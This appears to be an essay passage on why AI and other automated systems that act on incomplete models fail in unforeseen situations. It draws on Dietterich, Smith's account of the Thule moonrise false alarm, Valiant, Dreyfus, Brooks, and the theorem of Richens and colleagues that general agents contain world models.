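Marvin Minsky thought that people are robust because they usually know several ways to do something and can try another when one fails. Dietterich illustrates this with SATzilla, a program for satisfiability problems, in which the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. SATzilla first runs two solvers for a few seconds each. If neither succeeds, it measures 48 features of the problem, and a learned classifier uses them to choose one of seven solvers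 to run for the remaining time. On a set of 1,490 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each, SATzilla solved 92%, compared with 80% for the best of three individual solvers.

Switching works well here because a solver can check whether it has found a solution, and a failed attempt only wastes time. Most systems that act in the world have no such test. MYCIN could not have switched to another method for the cholera patient because it had no way to detect that two weeks of tetracycline was a bad answer.

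Without a reliable check, a system can still compare several methods and treat disagreement as a warning. The benefit depends on whether the methods fail in different situations. If two methods each miss 10% of dangers, they will both miss the same danger only 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they share a blind spot, and they will never disagree about those dangers. For example, two car diagnosis programs without a variable for the tailpipe would both blame the spark plugs for a tailpipe problem.

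### Limits on where a system may operate

Designers can avoid some unforeseen situations by restricting where and when a system runs. Dietterich describes the usual procedure for machines that could hurt people. Designers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine may run. They list the known hazards, put a margin of safety around each, and design the controls to stay outside those margins. A self-driving car might operate only in one city and keep at least two meters from pedestrians.

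Such limits work best when someone can check them without relying on the system's model. For example, a clerk can confirm that a blood sample comes from a pregnant woman before it reaches the pregnancy network. The limits help less against dangers nobody thought to list. A car can be within its limits on weather and streets and still have a potato in its tailpipe. Dietterich calls systems designed this way "robust yet fragile" because they withstand the hazards their designers knew about but remain vulnerable to new ones.

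He therefore recommends studying near misses, which can reveal a new hazard before it causes harm. Near misses are also hard to measure. If a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way, the car may pass at the required two meters and record no problem. To recognize the near miss, the car would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put, which requires a model of why pedestrians jump.

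## Is the weakness common to everything that acts on a model?

The remedies in the previous section limit the damage from gaps in a model, but most of them still depend on what a designer has described. Some writers have concluded that this is unavoidable. Their reasoning amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Any usable model leaves things out.
2. An action takes place in the whole world, not only in the part that the model describes.
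3. Something the model leaves out can decide how the action turns out.
4. A system guided only by its model cannot allow for what the model leaves out.

If all four are true, every such system will fail in some possible situations, whether it uses logic, probability or a neural network. Better engineering could make those situations rarer but never eliminate them.

### The moonrise at Thule

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith presented a version of this argument to a congress of physicians concerned about accidental nuclear war. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) starts with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the US early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back, which the designers had not foreseen. The people who met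 to assess the threat did not believe the report because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Smith asks whether a mathematical proof that the software was correct would have prevented the alarm. Such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do. Suppose the specification is "given a number C, find two numbers whose product is C". A program that always answers 1 and C meets this specification, although someone who enters 14 probably wants 2 and 7. At Thule, the program and its specification would both have relied on a model that left out the moon, so a proof could have succeeded without removing the fault.

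Smith distinguishes a program's relation to its model from the model's relation to the world. Logicians have a precise theory of the first relation, but he holds that we have no theory of the second. Running a simulation does not help, because the simulator is also built on a model.

This claim is too strong if it means that nobody can study the second relation systematically. PAC learning theory lets us do so for systems tested on real cases, as long as new cases come from the same source. But no theory can show, from the model alone, which of the model's omissions will matter. Smith was also worried about a planned US missile defense system, which could not have been tested realistically without a nuclear war.

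### Could a model leave nothing out?

Some models cover their subject completely. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) is generally pessimistic about controlling AI, but he accepts that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. The rules of the game define everything that can happen in it. They no longer do when a program controls something physical. For example, a robot playing on a real board can drop a piece, which the rules don't cover.

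Smith uses a refrigerator to show how quickly the omissions multiply. A buyer might specify an inside temperature of 3 to 6 °C, a volume of half a cubic meter, a power limit of 200 watts and a manufacturing cost below $100. A cold plastic bag could meet these requirements, and so could a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer might also put a running toaster inside and complain about the temperature. Contracts work because buyer and supplier share enough common sense to fill in what the requirements leave out.

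Dietterich gives two reasons why AI systems will always have to act without a complete model. One is that it is impossible to list every condition for an action's success, which is the qualification problem, or every consequence of the action. The other is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. He summarizes the theory of machine learning with a rough proportion:

error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data.

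The second reason is weaker than it looked in 2017, because large neural networks often learn well from far fewer examples than proportional scaling would require. Under proportional scaling, if a model with 10 adjustable numbers learns well from 1,000 examples, one with a million would need 100 million. The second reason still applies to rare events. If someone blocks a car's tailpipe on one morning in 10,000, a record of 1,000 mornings has a 90% chance of containing no example.

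Leaving things out also makes a model useful. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) advises designers to capture only the properties relevant to a model's purpose, but which properties are relevant changes with the situation. For example, a model for detecting missiles can ignore the moon until it rises in front of the radar.

Any usable model therefore leaves things out when a system acts in an open environment, but how much this matters varies. Smith borrows the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas where the relevant objects and relations are fairly clear in advance. His examples are warehouse inventories, the flight paths of landing aircraft and bacterial infections of the blood, which were one of MYCIN's fields.

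### Allowing for something without describing it

The next two premises are hard to deny. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect cars by their metal and often miss bicycles, which contain too little of it. He also once saw cross traffic get a green light while a tractor was only halfway across the intersection, because the lights were timed for faster vehicles.

The premise that a system cannot allow for what its model leaves out is more doubtful. A thermostat has one variable, the temperature near its sensor, and turns on the heating when that falls too low. It keeps a room warm whether the cold comes from an open window or a snowstorm, though its model includes neither. Similarly, a bridge designed to carry several times the expected load can survive some overloads that no engineer imagined.

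This kind of protection depends on assumptions of its own. A hot lamp next to the thermostat will keep the heating off while the rest of the room gets cold, and the thermostat will give no sign of a problem. Feedback also comes with a delay. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, argued that a regulator that responds to errors can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have no information about what to counteract. A thermostat acts only after the room has cooled slightly, which is harmless in a living room, but this kind of regulation is no use when the first error is fatal.

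The premise is too strong. A system can handle an unmodeled cause if it detects an effect of that cause in time and has a response that works whatever the cause is. Some situations will not meet these conditions, so the general argument still shows that no system acting in an open environment is safe from every surprise, though not that every surprise will defeat the system.

### Is brittleness inevitable only in programmed systems?

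Leslie Valiant, the founder of PAC learning, makes a narrower claim in *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013). He calls a subject "theoryful" if there is a good predictive theory of it and "theoryless" otherwise. Planetary orbits are theoryful for anyone who knows Newton's laws. Choosing an investment or a life partner is theoryless, because no equation guarantees success and nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. The distinction depends on who is deciding, so the mechanics of flight may be theoryful for a physicist but not for a bird.

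In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Valiant writes that "brittleness is inevitable in any system for the theoryless that is programmed", whether it uses logic or probability. He argues that each statement in such a system may look sensible to the programmer, but that statements combined in ways the programmer did not plan lead to unreasonable conclusions. MYCIN's developers ran into this problem when they found that experts could not always write rules one at a time.

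Valiant supports his claim with this reasoning but does not prove it. XCON's success is compatible with the claim, because DEC controlled its own products, which made configuring its computers largely theoryful.

He recommends learning instead. His example is Kofi Annan, later UN Secretary-General, who came from Africa to Minnesota as a student and thought the local earmuffs looked ridiculous until he walked around campus on a cold day and bought a pair. Valiant (2008), in *Knowledge Infusion*, proposes that computers learn their commonsense rules from the world in a way that puts an upper limit on errors in later reasoning. More learning effort lowers that limit.

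Learning only partly solves the problem, as Valiant recognizes. He writes that we should not expect good generalization if the world suddenly changes. Some environments are also too complex for any learner. For example, if a household encrypts its wireless messages well, a neighbor can record them for years without learning anything about their content. Programmed and learned systems therefore share the weakness, though they differ in how much of the world they can cover and how easily they can adjust.

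### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992) raised a more radical objection in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He argues that common sense is know-how, not a body of knowledge that somebody could write down. In his view, people acquire it by dealing with things and other people, and it depends on their interests, feelings and bodies. If so, Cyc was bound to disappoint, however many facts its staff typed in.

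A set of class notes, *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), illustrates the problem with a horse race. A jockey's past record helps to predict the result, and goldenrod growing beside the track normally doesn't, but it may decide the race if the jockey is allergic to it. A programmer could write rules about which facts are relevant, but would then need rules about when those rules apply, and so on without end. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* explains that putting a frame around a situation turns it into an artificial world. This is useful for tasks such as chess, but there is no "frame of all frames" that would let a robot respond to every situation.

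Savage's small worlds have the same limitation. Dreyfus goes further and doubts that skilled people act on a model at all. A beginner at chess follows rules about the value of pieces and control of the center, whereas a grandmaster often sees the right move immediately. Dreyfus finds no reason to think the grandmaster still follows rules unconsciously, just as someone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels does not go on using invisible ones. Wheeler (2008) writes in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus therefore traces AI's frame problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behavior.

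Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reproduces a hostile reply by the AI researcher Seymour Papert. Papert accuses Dreyfus of concluding that no program could do something because he could not imagine how one would. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepts that nobody has proved rule-based AI impossible, but calls it a research program that has stopped making progress.

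Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up well, but it does not extend easily to learned systems. The endless series of rules arises only if a program needs an explicit rule to decide what is relevant, and a neural network does not need one. A language model that has learned about allergies, goldenrod and racing from text can connect them without such a rule. Dreyfus welcomed neural networks for a similar reason: they learn to respond to situations from examples.

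A system can work without explicit rules and still depend on a model. Nobody gave the taxi network rules about streets, yet it relied on an internal record of the taxi's location. It is also unclear whether a grandmaster's skill helps in unforeseen situations, because that skill comes from long experience of similar chess positions.

### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to avoid the problem by leaving out the model. He proposed in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, according to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). In his view, a robot could behave intelligently by continually sensing and acting, without building an explicit description of its surroundings.

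Suppose a cleaning robot has no map. It drives forward, turns when its bumper touches something, and backs away when a light sensor underneath detects no reflection from the floor, so that it doesn't fall down the stairs. If someone moves the sofa, the robot has no outdated map to mislead it. It goes around a potato on the carpet as easily as it goes around a shoe, although it has no concept of either.

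But a black rug reflects very little light, so the robot will treat its edge as the top of a staircase and never clean the rug. The designer assumed that no reflection means no floor and built that assumption into the wiring. It works like a premise in a logical model, but it isn't written in a list where someone could find it. The robot stores no description of the room that could be wrong, yet it can still act on a wrong assumption about what its signals mean.

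Brooks's approach also works best when the present situation contains enough information to choose the next action. A patient with cholera may look much the same to a simple sensor whether the doctor is about to give an antibiotic alone or fluids as well. To choose well, the doctor needs some way to predict what will happen after each treatment.

### Why general agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues turned this last point into a theorem. They proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if its designers never gave it one. A world model here is a table that gives, within some margin of error, the probability that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another.

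The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that an agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities in the table never change. It also assumes that the agent can see the complete state, has at least two actions to choose from, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Finally, the agent must be competent at goals with up to n steps, meaning its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

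The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. For example, suppose a car starts on 90% of attempts. The agent can press a red button and succeed if the car starts at most k times in the next 100 attempts, or press a blue button and succeed if the car starts more than k times. A competent agent presses blue when k is 50 and red when k is 99. It switches when k is around 90, so its choices reveal the probability that the car starts. Repeating this for every action and state fills in the table. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

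|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The next table shows the largest possible error for an agent that is at least 90% as successful as the best one (δ = 0.1).

| Steps in the longest goals | Error for an event with a probability of 50% | Error for an event with a probability of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 0.47 percentage points |
| 101 | 7.5 percentage points | 0.15 percentage points |
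| 1,001 | 2.4 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

Agents that can handle longer goals need more accurate models. But the last column shows that even with goals of 1,001 steps, the possible error for the rare event is almost five times its actual probability. If a potato blocks the tailpipe on one morning in 10,000, the agent could treat this as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited goals or imperfect performance don't need to learn such rare transitions.

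They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. The cleaning robot is close to this case, so the theorem allows for machines of Brooks's kind, but it implies that they could not become generally capable without acquiring a model. The theorem shows that an agent's behavior contains enough information to reconstruct the model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

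Some of the theorem's assumptions turn out to be unnecessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment. The proof for random choices requires δ to be below 1/2 and gives less accurate estimates.

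People sometimes cite an older result, Roger Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), for the same purpose. They take it to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that responded identically to every state would meet this condition, but it would be odd to call it a model.

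The new theorem supports the general argument by ruling out one objection, that a capable planner could do without a model. But it does not show that the model must fail in unforeseen situations, because the theorem's environment has a complete list of states and fixed probabilities. An unforeseen development, such as a new bridge or a new disease, would change that environment.

Coping with such changes takes more knowledge. In earlier work, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a car's fuel level and meter reading always change together. An agent can plan well if it knows how often each combination occurs, even if it doesn't know that the fuel level determines the reading and not the reverse. It needs that causal knowledge once somebody tampers with the meter. An agent's success at many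 tasks in one environment is therefore weak evidence that it will cope when the environment changes.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

According to one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, if every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen. These theorems may seem to settle whether the weakness is common to everything that acts on a model.

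Suppose a light is either on or off on each of three days, which allows eight patterns. A learner sees the first two days and predicts the third. Whatever it saw, two patterns remain, one with the light on and one with it off, so any prediction is right in half of them. Averaged over all eight patterns, a learner that expects the light to stay as it was does no better than one that expects it to change.

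It follows that data justify a prediction only if the learner also assumes that some patterns are more likely than others. A method that does better than average in some worlds must do worse than average in others, so no method of learning or of repairing a model works in every world one can describe.

But the theorems do not show that all methods are equally good in the actual world, or that any particular system will fail there. They assume that all patterns are equally likely, which amounts to expecting noise. Computer programs shorter than 70 bits can produce fewer than one in a billion of the possible on-off sequences for 100 days. If the actual world were like a typical sequence, people could not learn anything either. Solomonoff's prior replaces the assumption that all patterns are equally likely with one that favors patterns short programs can produce.

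The theorems also don't cover situations that a model lacks the vocabulary to describe. The learner in the example has a complete list of eight patterns, so every outcome is a known unknown. The theorems are therefore a poor argument that unforeseen situations must defeat AI systems, although people sometimes use them that way.

### How people recover

People act on partial models too, and Smith insists that the limits apply equally to them. Still, the people at Thule avoided the mistake. They only had to consider that the alarm might be false for some reason they could not name, without needing to think of the moon.

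A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates this. Suppose an attack on a given day has a probability of one in 100,000 and would certainly set off the alarm, while a newly installed system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The odds are then 100 to 1 that an alarm is false. If Khrushchev's presence in New York makes an attack ten times less likely, the odds rise to about 1,000 to 1. The calculation doesn't depend on a list of causes for false alarms. It uses two facts that lay outside the radar's model, Khrushchev's visit and the age of the system. Treating all the causes as one also did no harm, because the response to a false alarm is the same whatever caused it.

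The people at the meeting also had time. Smith thinks a plan that requires a person to decide within seconds whether to launch missiles should worry us as much as a plan that lets a computer decide.

In ordinary life, people correct their models by acting and observing the result. Smith lists what this requires: senses that register what happened, the ability to assess it, the resources to rethink one's concepts, and mistakes small enough to recover from. MYCIN lacked even the first, because its consultation ended with a prescription and it received no information about what happened to the patient. An industrial robot with a camera and force sensors can at least detect that it has failed to grip a wheel.

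Smith adds that we ask people to be reliable rather than correct. A commander relies on a soldier to interpret orders, and a court-martial may punish the soldier for carrying out an order to murder civilians. When we instruct people, we assume that somebody will notice if the instructions no longer fit the situation. The designers of an expert system could usually expect this only of its user, not of the program.

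The human advantage is easy to exaggerate. Valiant observes that people are seldom surprised during a day, but most of what they predict is mundane, such as what other drivers will do. Economists did much worse at predicting the financial crisis of 2008. The design of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave the operators considerable room to intervene, but they failed to act appropriately. People are also slow to change their concepts. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus notes that they may spend weeks, months or years working through the implications of a new idea. So when people recover from a surprise within minutes, they are probably using concepts and methods they already have, much as the best AI systems did when they mastered unfamiliar games.

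Machines can have most of these advantages too. Engineers can give them more kinds of evidence, let them observe the results of their actions and slow down their decisions. There is another source of robustness in biology. Dietterich points out that organisms have survived a dangerous world without complete or even especially accurate models. They have spare ways to produce vital molecules, they vary from one individual to the next, and they spread out, so that a fire or drought does not reach them all. But this often protects the population and not the individual. A fleet of cars that all run the same software lacks the variety of a biological population, which is why so many Waymo cars stopped during the same power cut.

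### Incomplete, silent and beyond repair

People use the general argument to support several claims that are not equally strong. One is that every model is incomplete, which is true of any model of an open environment but not very worrying on its own. Drivers can reach their destinations with a road map that leaves out the trees, and a thermostat works even though it leaves out almost everything about the room except its temperature.

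Incomplete models do not always fail silently, as MYCIN's "unrecognized response" and the conflict measure show. But some unforeseen situations produce the same observations as a familiar one, as the potato does until the driver takes out the plugs. Only a further observation can distinguish the two, and it has to come before the system does something irreversible. Designers can therefore reduce silent failure by allowing more observations and more time, but they cannot eliminate it.

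A system's model can be repaired, either by people or sometimes by the system itself. Programmers added thousands of rules to XCON, Uber's engineers changed how their software tracked objects, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without human help. The general argument allows for such repairs, since an incomplete model can gain a variable later. It does not address the separate question of whether a system can form a concept that its training did not cover.

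The argument does limit how far anyone can guarantee that a repair will come in time or will work. The system has to survive the failure that reveals the gap, and the repair takes place in the whole world, not just the part the model covers. Smith reports that when people first recognized the moonrise problem at Thule, their attempt to override the signal failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.
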